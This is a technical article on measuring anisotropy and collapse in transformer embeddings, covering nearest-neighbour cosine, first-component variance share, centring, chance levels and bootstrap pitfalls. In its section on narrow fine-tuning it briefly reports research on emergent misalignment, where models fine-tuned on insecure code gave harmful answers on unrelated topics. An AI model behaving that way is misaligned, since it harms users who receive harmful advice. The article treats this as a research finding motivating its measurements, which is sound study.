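# Anisotropy and collapse in transformer embedding spaces: what nearest-neighbour cosine and first-component variance show

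## Embeddings, direction and spread: the background

An embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that represents a token or a text inside a model. Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, compute with these vectors throughout. The vectors mostly don't spread out over the space available to them. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual finding that the vectors concentrate in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated words or sentences have similar vectors.

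A set of vectors is anisotropic when its vectors are spread unevenly across directions. Two numbers help to detect this. Nearest-neighbour cosine is the cosine similarity between each vector and the most similar other vector in the set, averaged over the set. First-component share is the fraction of the set's total variance that lies along the line of greatest variance. Both take little compute for any model with open weights, but they are easy to misread, partly because "embedding" and "collapse" each have several meanings.

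### Four kinds of vector

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks each token up in an input table, a matrix with one row of $d$ numbers per vocabulary entry. At this point "bank" has the same vector in every sentence. The layers of the network then change it. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, a 2025 paper on how models arrange their token vectors, writes the step from one layer to the next as

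$$h^{i+1} = h^i + F^i(h^i),$$

so each layer adds something to the vector it receives and does not replace it. These running vectors are the hidden states. There is one per token occurrence per layer, and after a few layers the "bank" of a river and the "bank" with a vault have different ones, because attention (the operation that moves information between positions in a text) has brought in the context. After the last layer the model takes the inner product of the final hidden state with every row of an output table, also called the unembedding. The results are the scores from which it predicts the next token.

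Some models use one table for both input and output embeddings, which is called weight tying. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, list GPT-2, BERT and Gemma as tied and Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 as untied. Qwen3 models are tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion. *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that a token's input and output rows are largely orthogonal in untied models. Measurements of one table are therefore a poor guide to the other. A tied table seems to be mostly an output table. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, fitting a linear map between tables before comparing rows. The tied rows had a mean cosine of 0.719 with the untied output rows and 0.525 with the untied input rows. The two versions also differed in training data, but in a second pair of models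 the tied rows were again closer to the output rows.

A pooled text vector represents a whole sentence or document, and it is what search and clustering systems store. It can be the average of all the tokens' hidden states (mean pooling) or the last token's state. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, append a special end token and use its last-layer state. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025) found that, before any fine-tuning, an appended end token did consistently worse on clustering than the ordinary last token. Pooling alone also changes the geometry. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026), mean pooling on a frozen network gave an effective rank (a soft count of the directions in use) of 247, while a weighted mean over the last four layers of the same network gave 177.

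The choice of probe set, the tokens or texts whose embeddings are measured, can also mislead. An embedding table has one row per vocabulary entry, however rare, while running text gives one hidden state per token occurrence. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) point out in *Zipfian Whitening* that "the" makes up about 6% of English text and "isotropy" a few parts in a hundred million, yet a plain average over a word table counts them equally. That average mostly reflects rare words, and it can be some distance from an average weighted by how often each word appears in text.

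### Direction, mean and spread

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a space of several hundred dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so an average cosine of 0.5 between unrelated words is far higher than chance would produce.

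The mean vector $\bar z$ is the plain average of the set, and centring means subtracting it from every member. What remains is the spread, which the covariance matrix records:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^\top.$$

The entries of the covariance matrix $C$ give the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of $C$, ordered from largest variance to smallest. They are perpendicular, and the coordinates of the data along them are uncorrelated. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector.

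In two dimensions, a set of embeddings might form a cigar-shaped cloud of points away from the origin. The mean vector runs from the origin to the middle of the cloud. The first principal component runs along the cloud's length and the second across its width. Cosines depend on angles measured from the origin, not from the middle of the cloud. If the cloud is far from the origin, its points therefore lie in similar directions and have high cosines with one another, whatever the cloud's shape.

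A set of vectors is isotropic if it has no preferred direction, but authors differ on what this requires. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, require only that the covariance matrix be proportional to the identity, which means that variance is equal in every direction. In three dimensions, a ball of points is isotropic wherever it is centred, but a flat disk or a line is not. Yokoi and colleagues also require a mean of zero. Under their definition, vectors can be anisotropic because they share an offset, because their variance is unequal across directions, or both.

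The four corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), are enough to show how the two failures differ. One failure corresponds to sliding the whole square 10 units to the right, and the other to stretching it tenfold sideways without moving its centre.

| Four points | Mean pairwise cosine | Nearest-neighbour cosine | First-component share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original square | −0.33 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
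| Moved 10 to the right | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Stretched tenfold sideways | −0.33 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Moving the square raises both the mean pairwise cosine (the average over all pairs) and the nearest-neighbour cosine to nearly 1. It leaves the first-component share at 0.50, the lowest value possible in two dimensions. Stretching the square raises that share to 0.99. The mean pairwise cosine doesn't change, because points on the left cancel points on the right, but the nearest-neighbour cosine still rises sharply, because every point now has a neighbour on its own side in nearly the same direction. A high nearest-neighbour cosine is therefore not enough to identify the cause. In this case centring distinguishes the two causes, because it returns the moved square to its original values and leaves the stretched one unchanged.

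Yokoi and colleagues score two failures separately: a nonzero mean and uneven variance. The first score is one minus the ratio of the mean vector's length to the average length of the vectors, so it is 1 when the mean is zero. The second is the entropy of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to sum to one, divided by $\log d$, where $d$ is the embedding dimension. The exponential of the entropy before this division is the effective rank.

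Real models show both failures. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Mu and Viswanath reported in 2018 that trained word vectors share a dominant mean direction and a few large principal components. Rudman and colleagues found that the mean vector of GPT-2's hidden states has coordinates ranging from −32 to 198, which is a large offset concentrated in a few coordinates. An offset can also come mainly from an outlier dimension, a single coordinate with values far larger than the rest. In *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues measured mean-pooled sentence vectors from layer 8 of the multilingual model XLM-R. The mean pairwise cosine was 0.92, and one coordinate contributed 0.77 of it.

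Training can also change one property without the other. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, trained existing models further on single African languages. In Qwen3 4B, the final-layer mean pairwise cosine shifted by about 0.1, averaged over ten languages, while IsoScore, the variance-based measure of Rudman and colleagues, did not change to three decimal places. This evidence is only suggestive, because IsoScore hardly changes in this model under any treatment, and even a training penalty aimed directly at it raised it by only 0.006.

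### Four meanings of "collapse"

Collapse means that vectors become less distinct from one another, but researchers use the word for at least four different things, and a result about one is often irrelevant to another.

The oldest sense of anisotropy for transformer language models is the narrow cone, in which all the vectors point roughly the same way. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that the GPT-2 hidden states of randomly chosen words had a mean pairwise cosine of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 through 8, rising to almost 1 in the last layer.

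In dimensional collapse, vectors may differ a good deal, but only along some of the available directions. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, showed this in an image model with 128-dimensional embeddings, where some singular values of the covariance matrix fell to zero. They contrast it with complete collapse, where every input maps to the same point. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) measures the cone and dimensional collapse separately, using pairwise cosines for the cone and effective rank for the collapse.

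Neural collapse concerns labelled examples. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making errors on the training set. The last-layer vectors of each class shrank onto their class mean, while the means moved as far apart as possible, with equal angles between them. Test accuracy and robustness tended to improve at the same time. In the ideal case with ten equally common classes, after centring, each vector is identical to the others in its class, so nearest-neighbour cosine is 1. The variance, however, divides evenly over nine directions, so the first-component share is only about 0.11.

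Next-token prediction is a poor fit for neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) notes that the full geometry requires training to continue past zero error and the number of classes to be at most the embedding dimension plus one. If each vocabulary token is a class, there are usually far too many classes. Fine-tuning on a task with few labels could meet both conditions, which is one reason neural collapse matters for narrow training.

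Rank collapse happens within a single text, as its token vectors grow more alike with depth. Despite the name, it is different from a low effective rank across a corpus. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that a network made only of attention layers drives all tokens towards one common vector. Leaving constants aside, each layer cubes the remaining difference, so 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) extended the convergence result to masked attention, provided that all tokens can reach some common token directly or through others. Ordinary transformers largely avoid rank collapse because skip connections, the "$h^i +$" in the layer formula above, carry each token's own vector forward.

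### Narrow fine-tuning and the questions it raises

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large general corpus. It is narrow when the new data cover one task, domain or behaviour, such as a single language, legal search, or bad medical advice. The usual contrast is chat-tuning, which teaches a model to respond helpfully to thousands of kinds of request.

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the right answers given in the data. Preference-based training uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the one marked as better relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and updates favour those that scored well. For a generative model, all three methods act on output probabilities, so any change in the geometry of the hidden states is a side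 effect.

Contrastive training is different, because it acts on the geometry directly. For their text-embedding models Zhang and colleagues use a loss which, in simplified form, is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s(q,d^-_k)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity, $q$ a query, $d^+$ a relevant document, the $d^-_k$ irrelevant ones, and $\tau$ a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Lowering it pulls matching texts together and pushes the others apart. One would expect that to open up a narrow cone. It need not fill every dimension, though: the image model in which Jing and colleagues found dimensional collapse had contrastive training too.

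Low-rank adapters (LoRA) determine which parameters are trained, and they can be combined with any of these signals. The original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen and training adjusts only a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses $W + BA$. A low-rank correction to the weights does not imply low-rank embeddings, since $W$ still passes on all the variation it did before. If the adapters sit only inside the layers, as they commonly do, the input and output tables cannot change, so any effect has to appear in the hidden states or in vectors pooled from them.

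One reason to measure these properties after fine-tuning is that search systems rank texts by cosine. Another is that narrow training can have broad, unintended effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and got harmful behaviour on subjects unrelated to code. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions rose from 0% to about 20%, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the work, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026). If behaviour changes that broadly, the hidden states presumably do too.

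*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. It compared each model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning on the opening tokens of unrelated web text. The average difference carried recognisable information about the fine-tuning data, and adding it to a model's hidden states made the model write text similar to that data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that fine-tuning moved hidden states in overlapping directions on training prompts and on separate evaluation prompts.

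An average difference of this sort is a shared offset, one of the two ingredients of anisotropy. An offset that points along the old mean tightens the cone, while one that points against it can loosen the cone, so whether narrow fine-tuning raises or lowers anisotropy is an empirical question. Another question is whether the change matters. Researchers have generally taken low effective rank and high anisotropy as bad signs, and *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) is among the works that examine whether such measures predict performance at all.

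## How the two diagnostics are measured

For a set of embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_N$, nearest-neighbour cosine is

$$\mathrm{NN}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j\neq i}\cos(z_i,z_j).$$

The first-component share is

$$\mathrm{share}=\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_k\lambda_k}=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2},$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, largest first, and the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the embeddings minus their mean. The two forms are equal, and the second avoids building the covariance matrix.

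*The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) uses exactly this formula for the first-component share as its anisotropy score for hidden states. No paper seems to have introduced nearest-neighbour cosine as a measure of anisotropy or worked out which values count as high, but it does appear in appendices. An economic history paper, *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), reports both numbers to check a text encoder fine-tuned on old patents and book titles, and defines each in one line. The fullest procedure is in *LLaCO* (2026), a paper on language models that generate text by gradually removing noise from vectors, which calls the same quantity "maximum cosine". Anyone who reports nearest-neighbour cosine therefore has to explain how they computed it, and some of the choices change the result a lot.

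### Choices before the computation

*LLaCO* covers the input embedding tables of eight language models. It takes 4,096 random tokens from each vocabulary and compares each one with every other eligible token. It excludes special tokens, rows that correspond to no token, and rows of almost zero length, whose direction is meaningless. Sampling the tokens on one side of the comparison saves time without skewing the result. Sampling the candidates as well would lower the nearest-neighbour cosine, because with fewer candidates the nearest one is usually further away.

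Measuring hidden states or pooled text vectors also requires choosing a layer and a pooling method. Razzhigaev and colleagues ran English Wikipedia text through their models, grouped each layer's hidden states into batches of at least 4,096, and averaged the first-component share over the batches. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, kept one vector per text, the last token's state at the last layer. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, combined the sentence vectors from seven datasets into one set for each of nineteen encoders. These three procedures could give quite different numbers for the same model. The choice of layer alone can change the result, since Razzhigaev and colleagues found that in decoders, the GPT-style models that predict the next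 token, the first-component share was highest in the middle layers.

The first-component share requires centring by definition, because variance is spread around the mean. This step is easy to forget, since a singular value decomposition of the raw matrix also runs without an error and returns a plausible number. Cosine has no such convention. LLaCO's cosines are uncentred, whereas *Kronecker Embeddings* subtracts the mean before every cosine. Both choices are legitimate, and reporting both values takes almost no extra work. The uncentred value describes the vectors as a search system would compare them, while the centred value describes what is left after removing the shared offset.

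The last choice is whether to scale every vector to unit length. Cosine divides out length, so scaling changes nearest-neighbour cosine only if centring comes afterwards. The covariance matrix depends on length, so without scaling, a few very long vectors can produce a high first-component share by themselves.

### Two clouds of four points

Two small examples show how far apart the numbers can be, and how much the conventions matter. Cloud A is the square from the background section after its move to the right, with corners (11, 1), (11, −1), (9, 1) and (9, −1). Its nearest-neighbour cosine, rounded to 1.00 there, is more precisely

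$$\frac{11\cdot 9+1\cdot 1}{\sqrt{122}\,\sqrt{82}}=\frac{100}{100.02}\approx 0.9998.$$

Centring brings back the original square, with a nearest-neighbour cosine of 0 and a first-component share of 50%.

Cloud B consists of (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its mean is already zero. Each point is at a right angle to two others and directly opposite the third, so the nearest-neighbour cosine is 0. The squared coordinates add up to 200 horizontally and 2 vertically, so the first-component share is 200/202, or 99%.

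| Measure | Cloud A | Cloud B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour cosine, uncentred | 0.9998 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour cosine, centred | 0 | 0 |
| First-component share, centred | 50% | 99% |
| First-component share, uncentred | 99% | 99% |
| First-component share, scaled to unit length, then centred | 99.99% | 50% |

Without centring, the first component's share is 99% for both clouds, so it can't distinguish an offset from real elongation. Scaling the vectors to unit length reverses the ranking. Cloud B's elongation came entirely from two long vectors and disappears once all four have the same length. In cloud A, the scaled points lie on a short, nearly vertical arc of the unit circle, so almost all the remaining variance is vertical. Using only two dimensions exaggerates the effect in cloud A. Unit vectors crowded around one direction lose most of their variance along that direction, which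 is one of two dimensions here but would be only one of 768 in a typical encoder.

Cloud B is also less typical than cloud A. Its nearest-neighbour cosine is 0 only because each arm of the cross has a single point. Adding a fifth point at (9, 0) gives two of the five points a neighbour in exactly the same direction, which raises the average to 0.4. An elongated cloud of several thousand embeddings will nearly always have many points at each end, so it behaves more like the stretched square in the background section, where both numbers were high.

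### Three related measures

Most published studies report other measures, and three of them come up often enough to need formulas. If $\bar u$ is the mean of the vectors after scaling to unit length, then

$$\text{mean pairwise cosine}=\frac{N\|\bar u\|^2-1}{N-1},$$

which for a large set is just the squared length of $\bar u$. Nothing else about the cloud enters. It is therefore not a measure of isotropy, as *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) points out. The sign convention also needs checking, because Rudman and colleagues define their score as one minus the average, so that a high score means low similarity.

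The partition-function score compares the sum $F(u)=\sum_i e^{u\cdot z_i}$ across directions $u$:

$$I=\frac{\min_u F(u)}{\max_u F(u)},$$

where $u$ runs over the eigenvectors of $Z^\top Z$ and $Z$ is the uncentred matrix of embeddings. A score near 1 indicates isotropy. For cloud A the score is $e^{-10}$, about 0.00005. Halving all the coordinates gives $e^{-5}$, about 0.007, although every angle and every share of variance is the same as before. The exponential makes the score very sensitive to length, so it is risky to compare models whose hidden states differ in scale. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, found a score of about $5\times10^{-5}$ for BERT's hidden states and $5\times10^{-174}$ for GPT-2's on the same sentences. Some of that gap is presumably due to GPT-2's much larger coordinates.

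Effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k)$, where the $p_k$ are the shares of the spectrum, and it ranges from 1 to $d$. Two versions are in use. Li and colleagues compute the shares from the eigenvalues of the centred covariance matrix. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* uses the singular values of the output table, which are like square roots of eigenvalues and so less unequal, and then divides the result by the largest possible rank. Cloud B has an effective rank of 1.06 by the first method and 1.36 by the second before the division.

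Rajaee and Pilehvar also give a case in which mean pairwise cosine fails. They sorted GPT-2's hidden states for a set of sentences into clusters and subtracted each cluster's own mean. The centred points then lay along a horizontal line, with about as many on one side of the origin as on the other. Randomly chosen words had an average cosine near zero, which is usually read as isotropy. But the partition-function score indicated anisotropy, never rising above about $10^{-41}$ for any number of clusters they tried. They conclude that cosine similarity might not be a proper metric for isotropy, but their example is evidence against the average over random pairs in particular. Nearest-neighbour cosine would probably have been high on the same points, because words on the same side of the origin point in nearly the same direction.

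Parupudi reports both the share of variance along the top principal component (the first-component share) and the share in the single coordinate with the most variance. Rotating cloud B by 45 degrees leaves each coordinate with half of the variance, but the first-component share stays at 99%. The first-component share is always at least as large as the single-coordinate share. A large gap between them means that the dominant direction is spread over many coordinates rather than being a single outlier dimension.

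### What moves each number

Suppose each embedding is a fixed vector $m$ plus independent noise with variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The inner product of two different embeddings is then about $\|m\|^2$, because the noise terms nearly cancel. The squared length of each is about $\|m\|^2+ds^2$, because there the noise does not cancel. Dividing gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(z_i,z_j)]\approx\rho=\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2+ds^2}.$$

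With $d=768$, $s^2=1$ and $\|m\|^2=768$, the offset and the noise are equally large, and unrelated embeddings have a cosine of about 0.5. Nearest-neighbour cosine is somewhat higher. *LLaCO* gives the cosine of two vectors that share a component of equal strength as $\rho+(1-\rho)c$, where $c$ is their cosine after that component is removed. Here $\rho=0.5$. If the largest $c$ expected by chance among 10,000 vectors is about 0.15, as derived below, nearest-neighbour cosine is about 0.58.

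Centring subtracts $m$, so the centred share stays at $1/768$, or 0.13%, however large the offset. The uncentred share is $(\|m\|^2+s^2)/(\|m\|^2+ds^2)$, which is almost exactly $\rho$. In this model, it therefore measures almost the same thing as mean pairwise cosine.

Now suppose that only some of the embeddings move. A fraction $p$ of the probe set shifts by a vector $v$ and the rest stay where they were. This adds variance along a single axis, the direction of $v$, in the amount

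$$p(1-p)\|v\|^2.$$

With $\|v\|^2=768$ and $p=0.5$, the added variance is 192. The top eigenvalue rises from 1 to 193 and the total variance from 768 to 960, so the population share (the value an unlimited sample would give) rises from 0.13% to about 20%. The share is 8.4% at $p=0.1$ and only 1.1% at $p=0.01$. At $p=1$ it returns to 0.13%, because shifting the whole set by the same offset adds no variance.

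Correct measurements of the same model before and after narrow fine-tuning can show different amounts of change, depending on the probe set. If training moves legal texts and leaves other texts alone, the first component's share of variance does not change on a probe set made up only of legal texts or on one without any. It changes most on a half-and-half mixture.

In the half-and-half case with 10,000 vectors and no initial offset, mean pairwise cosine also rises, from 0 to about 0.13. Nearest-neighbour cosine rises from about 0.15 to 0.36 because the shifted vectors now have close neighbours among themselves. Centring brings mean pairwise cosine back to 0 but lowers nearest-neighbour cosine only to about 0.32, because the two groups remain separate, one on each side of the new origin. A nearest-neighbour cosine that stays high after centring suggests structure within the set, though not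 necessarily a dominant direction.

Other summaries of the same spectrum change by very different amounts, even though 767 directions are unchanged. Effective rank falls from 768 to about 333 if the shares come from eigenvalues, but only to about 745 if they come from singular values. Parupudi reports the participation ratio, another count of the directions in use. It is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares, and it drops to 24.

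The shift also needn't raise the first-component share. A pretrained model may already have a dominant direction, and if the new variance falls on an axis perpendicular to it, the total variance grows while the top eigenvalue stays the same. For example, if the top eigenvalue is 193 and the total variance is 960, training that adds a variance of 100 on a perpendicular axis would lower the share from 20% to 18%, even though the model had gained a new preferred direction.

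### Chance levels

Random directions also have nearest neighbours, and in a large set these are closer than one might expect. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.036 for $d=768$. Its distribution is nearly normal, and Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved that the angles in a random set, suitably scaled, approach the normal curve as the dimension and the number of points grow. The largest of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean, so by chance alone

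$$\mathrm{NN}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}.$$

For $n=10{,}000$ and $d=768$, the formula gives a chance-level cosine of about 0.15. The formula is slightly too high for realistic sets. LLaCO reports that, with about 130,000 candidates, it puts the largest draw at 4.85 standard deviations, while the exact expectation is 4.44. A similar correction for 10,000 vectors lowers the cosine to about 0.14. The chance level grows very slowly with the size of the set. Going from 1,000 vectors to 100,000 raises the formula's value only from 0.13 to 0.17.

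This is the chance level for the average vector's nearest neighbour. Cai and colleagues show that the squared cosine of the closest pair in the whole set is higher, near $4\ln n/d$, because there are about $n^2/2$ pairs to choose from. In the same example, the leading term gives a cosine of 0.22. Using that value as the baseline for nearest-neighbour cosine would make the baseline about 40% too high.

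Nearest-neighbour cosines in real input tables are well above chance. Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B has 4,096 dimensions and about 130,000 eligible tokens, so random directions would give a nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.07. LLaCO's measured value is 0.35. A shared offset explains little of the difference. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) found that pairwise cosines in nearly all the input tables it examined are mostly positive, sometimes by a wide margin, but Nemotron's mean pairwise cosine is only 0.027. Putting that into the formula for a common component raises the expected nearest-neighbour cosine from 0.07 to 0.09. The rest must come from tokens that have close neighbours, presumably spelling variants and words of similar meaning.

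Across all eight tables, mean pairwise cosine ranges from 0.016 to 0.030 and nearest-neighbour cosine from 0.23 to 0.49, a difference of more than a factor of ten. Depending on the table, 95% to 99.9% of pairs have a cosine within 0.1 of zero. On average, a token has a cosine above 0.3 with 0.4 other tokens in Qwen3-8B and with 12 in Moonlight-16B. Calling any of these tables collapsed in the narrow-cone sense because of its nearest-neighbour cosine would be misleading.

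For the first-component share, the lowest possible value is $1/d$, and a finite sample always gives more than that. Principal component analysis looks for the direction with the most variance in the sample, and it will find one that is high by luck. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the largest sample eigenvalue is close to

$$\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2,$$

a result that El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, take as their starting point. When $n=d$ it equals 4, so the share comes out four times too high. For 768 dimensions that means 0.52% where the truth is 0.13%. With 10,000 vectors the expected share is 0.21%, and with 100,000 it is 0.15%. A probe set of 200 texts would give 1.1% from pure noise. The smallest batch that Razzhigaev and colleagues allow, 4,096, equals the width of one of their models, Bloom-7B,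 so the fourfold inflation could apply there. In absolute terms the noise level is still only 0.1%.

These figures assume normally distributed noise. El Karoui and Purdom found much larger overestimates in simulated samples of 1,000 vectors whose lengths vary widely. With one dimension for every hundred vectors, the top eigenvalue was 17% too high for normal data and 49% too high for this heavier-tailed data. With one dimension for every two vectors, it was 188% and 1,493% too high. Hidden states may well resemble the heavier-tailed data, since their lengths can also vary widely. Scaling the vectors to unit length first removes this source of error but slightly changes what is measured.

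Strong dominant directions are much less affected. Say that one direction has variance $\lambda_1$, the others have variance 1, and $\gamma=d/n$. According to *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), the sample eigenvalue then tends to

$$\lambda_1\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{\lambda_1-1}\right)\quad\text{if }\lambda_1>1+\sqrt{\gamma}.$$

In the mixture example, with $\lambda_1=193$ and only 768 vectors, this gives 194, and the share rises from 20.1% to 20.2%. Below the threshold, the top sample component is nearly orthogonal to the true one. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls the change at the threshold the BBP phase transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. For $n=d=768$, the threshold corresponds to a true share of 0.26%. Sampling noise is therefore a serious problem when testing whether a nearly isotropic set has any dominant direction,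 but a minor one when the share is 10% or more.

The minimum of $1/d$ also makes models of different widths hard to compare. Rudman and colleagues correct for this by dividing the share of variance that the first $k$ components explain by $k/d$. For the first component alone, this gives 1 for the isotropic case at any width and 154 for the mixture example.

### Repeats, intervals and matched probe sets

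Exact duplicates raise the average nearest-neighbour cosine because each has a cosine of 1 with its copy. If a tenth of the vectors in the probe set have copies and the rest have a nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.15, the average is about 0.24. If every vector has one copy and the pairs point in random directions, nearest-neighbour cosine is 1, even though mean pairwise cosine is about 0 and the first-component share is near its floor. Duplicates hardly affect the share, because copying vectors at random leaves the covariance matrix roughly the same.

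The word "the" makes up about 6% of English text, so it would appear about 600 times in a sample of 10,000 tokens, with the same input-table vector each time. In the layers just above the input table, the copies differ only a little, so nearest-neighbour cosine there depends heavily on how often words recur. Keeping one occurrence of each token type, or skipping neighbours of the same type when taking the maximum, addresses this. For pooled text vectors, the problem is boilerplate and reprints. The economic history paper removes duplicate titles by word overlap, which catches reprints. It probably doesn't catch patents that describe different inventions in the same stock phrases, and the patent descriptions average only 17 words.

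A few close neighbours can raise the average nearest-neighbour cosine, so the distribution is worth reporting too. LLaCO reports a median of 0.48 for Moonlight-16B, with 1% of tokens above 0.81. For Qwen3-8B, the median is 0.21, with 1% of tokens above 0.51.

A bootstrap confidence interval is usually computed by drawing a new sample of the same size from the original, with replacement, and repeating the measurement many times. This inflates nearest-neighbour cosine because drawing with replacement creates duplicates, which have a cosine of 1 with each other. The chance that a drawn vector has a duplicate in the new sample is about $1-1/e$, or 63%, so a set with a true value of 0.15 would get bootstrap values around 0.69. It is safer to find each vector's maximum cosine once, in the original set, and resample those maxima. The interval then reflects variation in which vectors are averaged,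 but not in which candidate neighbours are available. If the vectors are hidden states, it is better to resample whole documents for either diagnostic, because tokens from the same document aren't independent.

Bootstrap intervals for the first-component share can be unreliable when no direction dominates. El Karoui and Purdom found that the bootstrap then overestimates the variance of the top eigenvalue, by a factor of four with ten vectors per dimension and by up to sixty with two. The bootstrap is reliable when the top eigenvalue is far larger than the others. In 768 dimensions, a bootstrap interval is therefore probably sound for a share of 20% but probably not for one of 0.3%.

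Mean pairwise cosine is easier to handle. *ChEmbed* (2025), a paper on searching the chemistry literature, measured it on two probe sets before and after fine-tuning. It fell from 0.570 to 0.030 on chemistry preprints and from 0.517 to 0.163 on encyclopedia passages, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.180 to 0.195 for the difference between the two falls. The paper does not draw inferences from another measure of representation geometry because the ordinary bootstrap was strongly biased for it. The model and training were the same for both probe sets, so the size of the fall depended heavily on the texts used to measure it.

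A comparison before and after fine-tuning needs the same texts, tokenization, layer, pooling and centring. The analyst can then subtract the two values text by text. The number of texts matters even when they come from the same source, because real corpora have clusters, which make nearest neighbours get closer with sample size faster than the chance formula predicts. Comparisons between separately trained models are harder. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* recommends comparing geometric measures only across models with matched training settings, after finding that batch size and weight decay alone could change effective rank considerably.

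### Nearest neighbours in other methods

Although nearest-neighbour cosine lacks a standard source, closely related quantities have established uses. One is a training penalty. *Spreading vectors for similarity search* (2018) introduced the KoLeo regulariser,

$$L_{\text{KoLeo}}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\rho_i,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance from vector $i$ to its nearest neighbour. It comes from an estimator of entropy, and minimising it spreads the vectors over the sphere. On unit vectors $\rho_i^2=2(1-\cos)$, so the penalty and nearest-neighbour cosine depend on exactly the same list of neighbours. They weight it differently. When a neighbour's cosine goes from 0.99 to 0.999, the average cosine barely changes, but that vector's term in the penalty rises from 1.96 to 3.11. A model trained with KoLeo should have few near-duplicates, though its average nearest-neighbour cosine may fall less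 than one would guess.

Another use is to estimate intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. In many dimensions there is a lot of room just beyond the nearest neighbour, so the second is usually almost as close as the first. With $\mu=r_2/r_1$ and $F$ the cumulative distribution of $\mu$, the dimension is

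$$m=-\frac{\ln(1-F(\mu))}{\ln\mu}.$$

*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) applies this estimator to hidden representations. At the median, where $F=0.5$, the formula becomes $\ln 2/\ln\mu$, so a median ratio of 1.05 implies about 14 dimensions. Adding an offset to every point or shrinking the whole cloud leaves the ratio of distances unchanged, so the estimate can't replace nearest-neighbour cosine as a sign of crowding. The estimator also fails on exact duplicates, because $r_1$ is then zero.

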